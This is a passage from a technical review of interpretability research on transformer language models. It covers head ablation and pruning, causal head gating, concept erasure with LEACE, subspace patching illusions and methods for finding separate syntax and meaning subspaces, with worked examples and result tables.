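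How a head is removed or replaced can determine the result. Suppose a head outputs 10 + *s*, where *s* is +1 for present tense and −1 for past. A later layer subtracts 10 from this output and adds 2*s*, which it gets from other heads, for a total of 3*s*. The model answers "present" if the total is positive. In the table, *s′* is the value of *s* for the other text.

| Ablation | Total | Accuracy |
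|---|---|---|
| None | 3*s* | 100% |
| Zero | 2*s* − 10 | 50% |
| Mean | 2*s* | 100% |
| Resampled | 2*s* + *s′* | 100% |

Zero ablation removes the constant 10, which doesn't depend on tense. Without it, the total is always negative, so the model answers "past" every time and the head wrongly looks essential. Mean and resampled ablation correctly show that the other heads are enough.

Mean ablation can also give later layers a value they never normally receive. This head outputs only 9 or 11, so its mean is 10, and later layers may process that value in odd ways. Resampling avoids this by using an output the head actually produced on another text. It can also test a single property. If the two texts differ only in tense, any change in the prediction must come from what the head carries about tense.

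### The pruning studies of 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed one head at a time in an English-to-French translation model and in a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI. The translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 96 heads. Only eight of them changed the BLEU score by a statistically significant amount when removed individually, and for four of those eight the score rose. The largest drop was 0.53, from a score of 36.05.

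"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" also tests the effect of keeping only the best head in a layer, one layer at a time. In BERT, this never lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The effect was also small for most layers of the translation model, but BLEU fell by 13.56 points for one of the layers that connect the French output to the English input.

Removing heads from many layers together did more damage than removing them one at a time. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how much the loss changes when a head's contribution changes slightly, then removed the least important ones first. Performance did not drop noticeably until they had removed about 20% of the translation model's heads or 40% of BERT's, and then it fell sharply. When they pruned only the encoder, removing 80% of its 96 heads lowered BLEU by about six points, to around 30, although hardly any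 of these heads had mattered on its own.

BLEU and accuracy measure overall performance, so these experiments don't show which aspects of language suffered. Before pruning any heads, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models with 48 encoder heads and found three recognisable roles. Positional heads give their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads pick out a grammatical relation clearly better than a fixed-distance baseline. One head in the first layer points to the rarest words in the sentence.

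They then pruned the encoder as follows:

1. They multiplied each head's output by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1.
2. They added a penalty on the expected number of open gates, along with random noise that discourages half-open ones.
3. They continued training the encoder and the gates. The decoder, which writes the translation, stayed frozen so that it could not take over the lost functions.

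Pruning 38 of the 48 heads in an English-to-Russian model lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. In a model trained on film subtitles, pruning 44 heads lowered the score by 0.25 BLEU. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads for all the roles, so the heads with recognisable roles tended to be removed last.

This is good evidence that those translation models relied on some heads with grammatical functions. However, the encoder could adapt as it lost heads, and some positional heads began to track grammatical relations too. The result therefore shows how few heads the model can translate with after retraining, rather than how many it originally used. Voita and colleagues also didn't check whether losing a head for subjects causes mistakes with subjects in particular.

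They also trained models from scratch with the same reduced sets of heads. The one with the fewest heads scored 28.41, compared with 28.90 for the matching pruned model and 29.6 for the full model. This again suggests that extra heads help partly by making training easier.

### When two heads carry the same information

Suppose two heads both output *s*, and the model predicts tense from the sign of their sum. Zeroing either head leaves *s*, so accuracy stays at 100%. Zeroing both leaves 0, so the model has to guess and accuracy falls to 50%. Removing one head at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters for tense, even though the model needs at least one of them.

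Testing every combination of heads is impractical because BERT-base's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and almost half a million groups of three. In an artificial task, researchers at least know how many heads should be necessary. Sagitova and colleagues could prune their simplified attention layer to about one head per hidden feature before performance suffered, but nobody knows how many features a real language model has.

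In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by fitting a gate for every head at once. They keep the model frozen and train the gates so that it predicts the right answers on a chosen task. They then continue the fitting twice from the same starting point, once with slight pressure on the gates to open and once with slight pressure to close. A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays open under pressure to close, "interfering" if its gate stays closed under pressure to open, and "irrelevant" if its gate follows the pressure.

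With the two tense heads above, pressure to close can shut one gate but not both. Which one shuts may depend on chance, so each head should look facilitating in some runs and irrelevant in others. Nam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the fitting ten times on Llama 3 models. These are the results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
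|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% of heads | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

They conclude that the models contain several groups of heads that overlap little and can each do the task. But the groups are not random. On syntax, about a quarter of heads were facilitating overall. If each run had picked a random quarter, about 94% of heads would have appeared at least once and practically none every time. Some of the variation may also come from the fitting procedure rather than the model, but either way, a single run is not enough to identify a syntax head.

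### Harm in both directions

If removing a head harms tense more than topic, the reason may simply be that tense is more fragile and suffers first from any damage. To show that two heads have different roles, one needs harm in both directions. Removing head A should harm property A and spare property B, and removing head B should do the reverse. Neuropsychologists, who compare patients with different brain injuries, call this a double dissociation. With invented accuracies, it might look like this:

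| Removed | Tense | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 95 |
| Head A | 60 | 94 |
| Head B | 93 | 62 |

One property being more fragile than the other can't explain these numbers, because neither property is always harmed more. If several heads carry the same information, A and B may have to be groups of heads instead of single heads. Removing random heads from the same layers gives a baseline for how much harm any removal would do.

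*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this test. The method uses one vector per token, taken from the matrix that converts a model's final hidden state into next-token scores. To find heads for countries, it keeps only the vectors for country names and measures how much of the variation in each head's output they can reconstruct. It then multiplies the outputs of the best-matching heads by −1.

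In Mistral 7B, flipping eight of the 1,024 heads clearly lowered scores on trivia questions whose answer is a country, while scores on other questions fell more gradually. Ten random sets of heads from the same layers had no significant effect when flipped, so the damage depended on which heads were chosen. The result doesn't show the reverse, that flipping different heads hurts other questions more than country questions, so questions about countries could still be more fragile than the rest.

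Flipping the sign of a head's output also has a larger effect than removing the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score for "France", other heads add 0.8, and the best wrong answer scores 0.5. Without the head, "France" still wins with 0.8. With the head flipped, "France" scores −0.2 and loses. Flipping can therefore make a head look necessary even when the model would give the right answer without it.

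Basile and colleagues did get results in both directions with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They chose 16 heads for each of several image-recognition tasks and tested each set on all the tasks. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the normal level.

| Heads flipped | Handwritten digits | Satellite images | Textures | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For handwritten digits | 28 | 90 | 92 | 53 |
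| For satellite images | 100 | 64 | 86 | 61 |
| For textures | 100 | 94 | 94 | 72 |
| For traffic signs | 94 | 83 | 96 | 1 |

Digits and satellite images pass the test, since flipping the heads for either task harms that task much more than the other. Both directions matter because accuracy on traffic signs falls whichever heads are flipped, even those for textures, so the near-total collapse in the last row may be partly due to fragility. The heads for textures fail the test because flipping them harms textures less than flipping the heads for satellite images does.

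In another experiment, flipping 16 heads chosen for colour words removed almost all colour words from LLaVA's image captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original level. The same method also worked for sentiment words and quantity words. But each test counted only the kind of word it targeted, so the results don't show whether flipping the colour heads also affects sentiment words.

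Nam and colleagues compared prompts that give ten examples of a task, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, with instructions that describe the task in words. They fitted gates on five tasks so that one kind of prompt kept working and the other failed, then tested the gates on a sixth. With plurals as the sixth task, the gates meant to keep the example prompts working lowered accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. The gates meant to do the reverse lowered it to 0% with examples, but also to 21% with instructions.

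So the heads for the two kinds of prompt are partly separate. Accuracy held up on four of the six tasks when the gates were meant to preserve examples, and on three when they were meant to preserve instructions. The fitting procedure rewards this separation, so the unseen sixth task is an important check. However, the experiment concerns how a model works out its task, not aspects of language such as tense or style.

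### English heads and Hindi heads

In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) zeroed 384 heads of the multilingual model Aya-23 8B, one at a time, to test whether some heads serve only one language. After each removal, the model answered the same 500 reading-comprehension questions in English and Hindi, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the answers. Some heads affected only the English score, some only the Hindi score, some both, and some neither.

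The design is good because it uses the same questions in both languages and looks for harm in both directions. But the study has no random baseline or significance test, and chance could produce much the same result. Suppose removing any head changes ten of the 500 answers, each equally likely to become right or wrong. In about 2% of cases, at least nine of the ten would change in the same direction, shifting the score by 1.6 points or more. Among 384 heads, chance would then produce about eight apparent English heads and eight apparent Hindi heads, probably with no overlap.

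In one of Naufil's examples, the model correctly answered "insoluble uranium compounds" when asked which type of substance poses the greater risk. Removing any one of eight heads, spread over seven layers, changed the answer to "soluble uranium compounds". The two answers probably had nearly equal scores, so a small disturbance could reverse them. It seems unlikely that all eight heads specialise in whatever this question requires.

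### Which heads find a fact in a long text?

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, looked for specialised heads to reduce the computation that attention requires on long texts. Linear attention requires less than ordinary attention because it compresses everything read so far into a memory of fixed size, but it is worse at retrieving exact details. They therefore wanted to keep ordinary attention only in the heads that need it.

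Tan and colleagues began by comparing the outputs of the 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B. Within a layer, some pairs of heads have very similar outputs, but in most layers at least one pair has almost perpendicular outputs. They infer that the heads are not redundant copies. But perpendicular outputs can still carry the same information, and a layer with 16 heads has 120 pairs, so finding one such pair is not surprising.

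Their ablations are more informative. They hid a number in a long text, asked the model for it, and made a second version of the text with a different number. They then ran the model on the original text but replaced one head's output with its output from the second version. The measure is the gap between the scores of the original and the replacement number:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{one head replaced}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{second version}}}$$

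A value of 0 means that replacing the head did not change the gap, and 1 means that it changed the gap as much as replacing the whole text.

Using scores instead of accuracy helps measure the contribution of redundant heads. In the example of two heads that both output *s*, the total is 2 for present tense and −2 for past. Replacing one head's present-tense output with its past-tense output gives 1 − 1 = 0, halfway between the two totals. Each head therefore gets an importance of 0.5, although removing either would leave accuracy at 100%.

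This does not solve backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails and then take over. Tan and colleagues therefore hold the outputs of all later attention layers fixed while replacing a head, so that later heads cannot compensate. They also trace which earlier heads feed into the important ones.

Only 29 heads, or 6.5%, had an importance of at least 0.01, while 407 were below 0.005. Removing the top few cut retrieval from nearly perfect to a small fraction, but removing the same number of random heads had almost no effect at first. So in this model, retrieving a detail from a long text depends on a small set of heads.

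They next kept ordinary attention in a quarter of the heads, converted the rest to linear attention, and retrained the model. The table compares four ways of choosing which heads keep ordinary attention. The model's original limit was 32,000 tokens.

| Heads kept | Retrieval within the limit | Retrieval beyond it | Hard reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important overall | 98.7 | 81.7 | 31.7 |
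| Most important in each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 31.9 |
| Random in each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 27.9 |
| Random overall | 59.4 | 33.0 | 26.2 |

Tan and colleagues argue that this choice should be made by head rather than by layer. The table only partly supports this. When every layer keeps the same number of heads, choosing the important ones does no better than the original limit (65.2 against 65.3). The large gain in the table comes from letting some layers keep more heads than others.

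The importance scores also seem to miss something. When Tan and colleagues kept only the top tenth of heads, about 45, retrieval beyond the limit fell from 81.7 to 60.6, even though only 29 heads had looked important. They suggest that either the scores are incomplete or the retraining can't preserve the ability with so few heads. The study also doesn't identify the reverse case, heads that matter for another ability but not for retrieval.

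### Erasing a property

If a property is spread over many heads, or shares a head with other properties, researchers can erase its subspace from the hidden state instead of removing a head. This leaves the rest of the hidden state in place.

Iterative nullspace projection does this by training probes. It trains a linear probe for the property, removes the direction that the probe reads, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. LEACE, a newer method, does it in one step. It makes the average vector of every class the same while changing the vectors as little as possible, and this guarantees that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess. For a property with two classes, with the overall average already subtracted from *h*, the formula is

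$$\hat h = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where δ is the difference between the two class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of *h* vary together.

The two methods can have very different side effects. Let *s* again be tense, and let *u* be +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Suppose we want to erase tense from the hidden state (*s* + *u*, *u*), and all four combinations of *s* and *u* are equally common.

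| Verb form | Hidden state | One round of projection | Two rounds | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, present | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Singular, present | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Plural, past | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Singular, past | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The first probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which gives *s* exactly. Removing the probe's direction leaves enough information for a new probe to predict tense with 75% accuracy. The second round removes the rest of the tense information but also removes number. LEACE erases tense and leaves number intact.

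Amnesic probing tests whether a model relies on a property by erasing that property from a hidden state, letting the model finish its computation, and checking whether its predictions get worse. If researchers had used two rounds of projection in this example, they might have blamed the loss of tense for errors caused by the loss of number.

Erasing any directions may do some damage, so one control is to erase a random subspace of the same size. This is a weak control because 19 random directions out of 768, for example, contain on average only 2.5% of the variation in the hidden states, while the 19 directions for a linguistic property may contain much more. A stricter control would erase directions with as much variation as the property's own, or check that probes can still recover other properties.

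Erasure can also leave information that a nonlinear layer could use. Suppose a number in the hidden state is 2 or −2 for present tense and 1 or −1 for past, with both signs equally common. The average is 0 for both tenses, so LEACE changes nothing, but the tense can still be computed from the number's absolute value.

### Removing syntax to recognise AI-written text

Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, removed heads and erased properties to improve a classifier that separates human writing from AI writing. The classifier was a logistic regression trained on the hidden states of a frozen RoBERTa, averaged over each text. Such detectors are almost perfect on the kind of text they were trained on, but much worse on other kinds. Kuznetsov and colleagues suspected that information about topic and style in the features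 causes these errors.

Each detector was trained on one source, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, and tested on the others. In a separate test, each was trained on text from one language model and tested on text from others.

| Change to the features | Accuracy on new sources | Accuracy on new language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| All heads in layer 1 removed | 76.0 | 82.6 |
| All heads in layer 4 removed | 74.6 | 83.7 |
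| Selected heads removed | 74.3 | 80.0 |
| Top-level phrases erased | 75.1 | 83.1 |
| Tree depth erased | 73.9 | 83.0 |

The average gains are small, but the effect varies widely between pairs of sources. Removing the heads of layer 1 changed accuracy by between −7.1 and +18.9 points. The selected heads raised average accuracy on unfamiliar text much more on the dataset used to choose them, from 70.1% to 79.2%. They were chosen using examples of every source and language model in that dataset.

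Erasing tense or number made no significant difference. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that overall sentence structure makes the detector less accurate on new sources, while local grammar has no effect. This is plausible, but erasing some properties also removes more directions than erasing others. LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions for a property with k classes, so it removes one for tense, up to seven for tree depth and up to 19 for the sequence of top-level phrases. The gains on new sources follow the same order, so the number of erased directions might explain part of them. It can't explain all the results, because erasing information about whether two neighbouring words have been swapped also removes one direction, yet it made detection worse on new language models. Erasing 19 random directions would help to separate the two explanations.

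The same study shows that the information probes can read from a model can differ from the information a detector uses. Kuznetsov and colleagues removed the heads of layer 1 from BERT and tested ten linguistic properties with probes. No probe score fell by more than two percentage points, yet the detector's accuracy on new language models fell from 81.9% to 77.8%. The detector must have relied on something in those heads' contribution that the ten probes did not measure.

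### Swapping in a value from another text

Instead of erasing a property, researchers can give it the value it has in another text. Subspace patching runs the model on text A and saves a hidden state. It then runs the model on text B and replaces only the part of the hidden state that lies in the chosen subspace. For a single direction *v* of length 1, the new hidden state is

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

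If A is in the present tense, B is in the past, and the patch makes the model continue B in the present, then *v* seems to be the direction the model uses for tense.

Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that this conclusion can be an illusion. A patch can work through a path that is normally dormant. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state records tense but later layers ignore it. The second entry strongly affects the output but is 0 for every ordinary text. The hidden states are then (1, 0) for text A and (−1, 0) for text B. Now patch along the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the two entries:

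1. The value along *v* is 0.707 for A and −0.707 for B, a difference of 1.414.
2. Multiplying this difference by *v* gives (1, 1).
3. Adding that to B's hidden state gives (0, 1).

The second entry is now 1, so the output changes in a way that depends on the tense of A. But the model never uses this part of the hidden state for tense. The patch moves information from an entry that later layers don't use into one that they do. Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect may be especially likely to find such combinations.

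Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, showing that it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argue that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they credit the examples with moving the field forward.

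The dispute is largely about how often illusions occur and what should count as one. The arithmetic above shows that they are possible, so it makes sense to check for them. One check is to patch the whole hidden state. In the example, this turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, which would be strange if the hidden state contained the tense the model uses. Another is to compare the patched state, (0, 1), with the states that ordinary text produces, which never include it. If the hidden states had been (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with later layers still using only the second entry, the same patch would have turned B's state into (1, 1). Both checks would then have supported the direction, even though its first entry has no effect on the output.

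## Are linguistic features stored in separate subspaces, and do these follow the heads?

Researchers choose the subspaces they patch or erase, and these need not match any head. A model might keep tense and number in separate subspaces of the hidden state while every head reads a mixture of both, as in the earlier example of mixed heads. Whether features have their own subspaces is therefore a separate question from whether the boundaries between heads follow those subspaces. Finding perpendicular subspaces is by itself weak evidence that features have their own, because small random subspaces of a 768-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular too.

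### Syntax and word senses in BERT

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif et al., 2019) popularized the idea of separate subspaces for syntax and meaning. Earlier work had found a matrix that transforms BERT's word vectors so that the squared distance between two words roughly equals the number of steps between them in the parse tree. Coenen and colleagues found that word vectors also cluster by sense, with "die" as in death far from "die" as in dice. They suggested that position can represent both syntax and meaning because each has its own subspace.

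To look for a subspace of word senses, they trained a matrix to bring together uses of a word in the same sense and push apart uses in different senses. They then assigned each new use of a word to the sense with the nearest average vector. As a control, they repeated this assignment with random matrices of the same shape. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense scores 64.8.

| Dimensions | Trained matrix | Random matrix |
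|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| 128 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| 64 | 70.2 | 68.0 |
| 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

The trained matrix needs only 128 dimensions to score as well as the full vector. But 128 random dimensions achieve about three quarters of its gain over always choosing the most frequent sense. Word senses seem to be easy to read from almost any large enough part of the vector, so the trained matrix's score is only weak evidence that they have a special subspace.

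The evidence that the two subspaces are orthogonal is weaker still. Coenen and colleagues multiplied the sense matrix by the syntax matrix and examined the product's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its main directions. These fell to zero faster than the singular values of either matrix alone, which they took as a sign that the subspaces are orthogonal. But the values also fall faster when the two matrices are identical. If a matrix has singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, multiplying it by its own transpose gives 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. Coenen and colleagues present separate subspaces as a conjecture, and their results don't support more than that.

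### Small subspaces, some inside others

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, measured how many dimensions a feature needs. They trained a projection to *d* dimensions together with a small nonlinear probe, and looked for the smallest *d* whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best. They also ran control tasks with arbitrary labels, like those of Hewitt and Liang. These are the results for layer 4 of BERT-base:

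| Task | Accuracy | Dimensions | Control accuracy | Control dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88% | 6 | 80% | 128 |
| Type of relation between two linked words | 90% | 5 | 38% | 256 |
| Whether one word depends on another | 77% | 13 | 79% | 10 |

Six dimensions out of 768 are nearly enough to distinguish 45 parts of speech. The small number of labels alone doesn't explain this, since the control task also has 45 labels but requires 128 dimensions. For dependencies between words, the control requires no more dimensions than the real task, which Hernandez and Andreas attribute to the control being too easy.

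The paper calls the layers it probes "heads", but it uses whole hidden states, so these results are not about attention heads. They do show that a head of size 64 has room for several such features, but they don't rule out a second copy of a feature outside its small subspace, elsewhere in the vector.

Some of the subspaces lie inside others. Within the subspace for all parts of speech, Hernandez and Andreas searched for a smaller one that distinguishes kinds of verb (such as past and present forms), and within that, one that covers only present-tense forms. They found such nested subspaces in many layers, though a few early BERT layers had none for nouns. Nesting makes it hard to assign one aspect to each head, because there is no single right way to divide the space, and a head for verbs would have to overlap with a head for parts of speech.

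They also set coordinates of BERT's hidden states to zero one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal did the least harm. The probe needed more than half of the 768 coordinates to stay within five points of the best accuracy, compared with fewer than ten learned directions. The true number of coordinates could be lower, because they didn't retrain the probe after each removal and a different search might have found a smaller set. Still, the features don't appear to line up with small groups of coordinates.

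Their last experiment tested whether BERT uses these subspaces. They found a four-dimensional subspace that distinguishes kinds of noun and a three-dimensional one that distinguishes kinds of verb, and erased each from the final hidden state. BERT then had to fill in a missing word in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", where the noun and verb have to agree. Erasing the noun subspace made it worse at choosing between "author" and "authors" but had little effect on its choice of verb. Erasing the verb subspace did the reverse. BERT still predicted the right word class for each gap, and the probability it gave to nouns in the noun position fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

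The harm occurs in both directions, and the subspaces are much smaller than a head. However, the experiment used only a few dozen sentence frames. It also examined the final hidden state, which feeds almost directly into the choice of word, so it shows how BERT prepares its output but not how it computes agreement in earlier layers.

### One rotation for several structures

A probe trained on syntax and another trained on meaning each find their own directions, which makes them hard to compare. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, solved this by giving all the probes the same coordinate system. The older probe for parse trees uses a matrix *B* and predicts the distance between words *i* and *j* as $\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$. Any matrix can be written as a rotation, then a stretch along each axis, then another rotation (counting reflections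 as rotations). The last rotation doesn't change lengths, so it can be dropped:

$$\text{distance}_{ij} = \lVert c \odot V^\top (h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Here $V^\top$ is the rotation, *c* is a scaling vector with one number per dimension, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. To probe several structures at once, Limisiewicz and Mareček train one shared rotation and a separate scaling vector for each structure. Suppose the rotated difference between two words is (2, 1, 1). If the scaling vector is (1, 0, 0) for syntax and (0, 1, 1) for word meaning, the predicted distance is 4 in the parse tree and 2 in meaning. The two structures share no dimensions because no entry is nonzero in both scaling vectors.

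They applied this to BERT-large, whose hidden states have 1,024 entries, with four kinds of structure: syntax (the parse tree), hypernymy (a tree of word meanings in which, for example, "dog" comes under "animal"), the word's position in the sentence, and, as a control, randomly generated trees. The table compares the overlap between the dimensions used for distances in layer 16 with the overlap expected if each structure's dimensions were chosen at random (for instance, 126 × 131 / 1,024 ≈ 16).

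| Structures | Dimensions used | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and hypernymy | 126 and 131 | 0 | 16 |
| Syntax and position | 126 and 70 | 23 | 9 |
| Hypernymy and position | 131 and 70 | 7 | 9 |
| Syntax and random trees | 126 and 262 | 30 | 32 |

Syntax and hypernymy shared far fewer dimensions than expected by chance, even though training did not penalise sharing. Syntax and position shared more, which makes sense because neighbouring words are often grammatically linked. The separation between syntax and hypernymy was complete in layer 6, weaker in the first layer, and almost absent in the last.

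This is better evidence for separate subspaces than the 2019 results, though it covers a narrow notion of meaning. The hypernymy distances compare nouns only with nouns and verbs only with verbs, so they don't capture the difference between nouns and verbs, which matters a lot for syntax. Limisiewicz and Mareček say that other annotations of syntax and word meaning might overlap.

Without the rotation, the probe could only weight BERT's original coordinates, and its correlation with the true distances fell from 0.84 to 0.51 for syntax and from 0.80 to 0.56 for hypernymy. The unrotated probe has far fewer parameters, which may explain part of the drop. But if some set of original coordinates had contained most of the syntax, the unrotated probe should have done nearly as well as the rotated one.

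### Syntax and meaning in newer models

BERT is now mainly of historical interest. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, asked a similar question about DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. They isolated syntax and meaning by averaging:

1. To get a sentence's syntactic average, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of word classes. "We must carefully observe the rules" has the same sequence as "We can barely see the stars".
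2. To get its semantic average, they averaged the vectors of its translations into six languages.
3. To remove either one, they subtracted the part of the sentence's vector *x* that lies along the average *m*, which leaves $x - \frac{x \cdot m}{\lVert m \rVert^2}\,m$.

They then tested whether a linear probe could identify the sequence of word classes, and whether the sentence's paraphrase was among the three nearest of about 2,000 candidates. The table gives the best score in any layer.

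| Removed from the sentence | Word-class sequence | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its syntactic average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Another sequence's average | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Its semantic average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Another sentence's semantic average | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Each removal leaves the other property intact. Removing syntax even made paraphrases easier to find, perhaps because a paraphrase usually differs from the original in its syntax. These results are more informative than the unsurprising finding that subtracting the average of all sentences with a given structure makes that structure hard to recognise.

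A second measure checks whether sentences that are neighbours in one set have counterparts that are neighbours in another. For example, if sentence 5 is closest to sentence 80, their paraphrases should also be close to each other. By this measure, removing meaning left syntactic similarity almost unchanged, but removing syntax clearly reduced semantic similarity, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax also removes information about who did what to whom. The probe scores may not reflect this loss because they come from the best-performing layer.

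So syntax and meaning are partly separable in this model, but the study doesn't identify a syntax subspace that a head could read. A head applies the same matrix to every text, while the direction removed for syntax depends on the sentence's structure and the one removed for meaning depends on the individual sentence. The averages for 2,000 meanings could span up to 2,000 dimensions, which might overlap with the directions for syntax. Even in the middle layers, the two averages account for at most about 40% of a sentence vector's squared length.

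Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, separate the language of a text from its meaning. They trained a classifier to recognise each token's language from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, and used its weights to define a language subspace. They called everything perpendicular to it the semantic subspace. They split the hidden states of layer 15 into these two parts and carried each through the remaining layers separately, keeping the attention weights and neuron activations of the original run. When they asked in English, French and German for the native language of the Dutch mathematician Thomas Stieltjes, the semantic part gave tokens such as "Dutch" and "Holland" all three times. The language part gave common words or word fragments in the language of the question, such as "nicht" and "eine" for German.

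The method makes the two subspaces perpendicular, so their perpendicularity is not a finding about the model. The semantic subspace also contains syntax, position and anything else the language classifier doesn't use. The decoded tokens suggest that the language subspace carries little of the answer, but the same might be true of any small subspace. Repeating the split with a random subspace of the same size would show how much of the result depends on language.

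### Finding subspaces without labels

In all of these studies, researchers decided in advance which features to look for. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) instead looks for natural divisions in the hidden states. Its method, neighbour distance minimisation, is based on the assumption that superposition lets a model pack features into the same few dimensions without much interference if they never occur together. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "under", so these two features can share dimensions. But "the" can occur in a text about any topic, so the previous token and the topic need separate dimensions. Features should therefore form groups, with overlapping directions within each group and perpendicular subspaces for different groups.

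The first test of this used a tiny network that had to compress 40 features into 12 numbers and then recover the features. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature per group was active at a time. After training, features from the same group overlapped, while features from different groups were perpendicular.

To find such groups when nobody knows the features, the method learns a rotation matrix *R*, applies it to every hidden state, and cuts the result into *S* blocks of consecutive coordinates. In each block, it finds every hidden state's nearest neighbour. It then adjusts *R* to make these distances as small as possible:

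$$\min_{R}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\lVert \hat h_n^{(s)} - \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)} \big\rVert \qquad \text{with } \hat h_n = R h_n \text{ and } R^\top R = I$$

Here $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is block *s* of the *n*th rotated hidden state, and *n*\* is its nearest neighbour in that block. In the toy networks the distance is the ordinary one shown here.

Suppose that hidden states encode one of 100 previous tokens and one of 100 topics, and that there are 1,000 texts. If one block contains only the previous token and another only the topic, about ten texts share each value, so nearly every text has an identical neighbour in each block. If the wrong rotation mixes the two in one block, there are 10,000 possible combinations and only about one text in ten has an exact match, so neighbours are further apart.

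There is also a more general justification. The distance to the nearest neighbour is a rough guide to entropy, which measures how unpredictable a vector is. The dependence between the blocks is

$$C = \sum_{s=1}^{S} H\big(\hat h^{(s)}\big) - H\big(\hat h\big)$$

where *H* is entropy. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole vector, so reducing the entropy of the blocks makes them more independent.

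The impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues still applies to this method. If the hidden states followed the same bell curve in every direction, all rotations would give the same neighbour distances, and the method could not choose between them. It depends on real hidden states being more clustered than that.

The method also determines the size of the blocks. It starts with many small blocks of equal size and regularly scores each pair by their estimated mutual information divided by their combined size. It merges pairs that score above a threshold and continues training until no such pairs remain. In a toy network with four groups of features, the pairs that belonged together scored 0.55 and 0.49, and all other pairs scored below 0.03. The method recovered the groups almost perfectly in small toy networks but made some mistakes in larger ones.

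### Testing the subspaces in GPT-2

Huang and Hahn chose GPT-2 Small as their real model because earlier research had worked out how it performs certain tasks. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another is to supply the last two digits of a year. They patched one subspace at a time with its value from a text that differed in one piece of information, such as the previous token, and measured how much the output changed. If a single subspace stores that information, patching it should have a large effect and patching the others should have almost none.

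They summarised this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. It is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and 0.9 if only one of ten has any effect. The table averages the coefficients for the raw effects, the effects relative to each subspace's size, and the effects relative to its variance. All the methods use blocks of the same sizes. The "feature clusters" comparison groups related features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a long learned list.

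| Information | Original coordinates | Random rotation | Feature clusters | Neighbour distance minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token (layer 4) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Whether the repeated name came first or second (layer 6) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| The same (layer 8) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The repeated name itself (layer 8) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Last two digits of the year (layer 9) | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
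| Average | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

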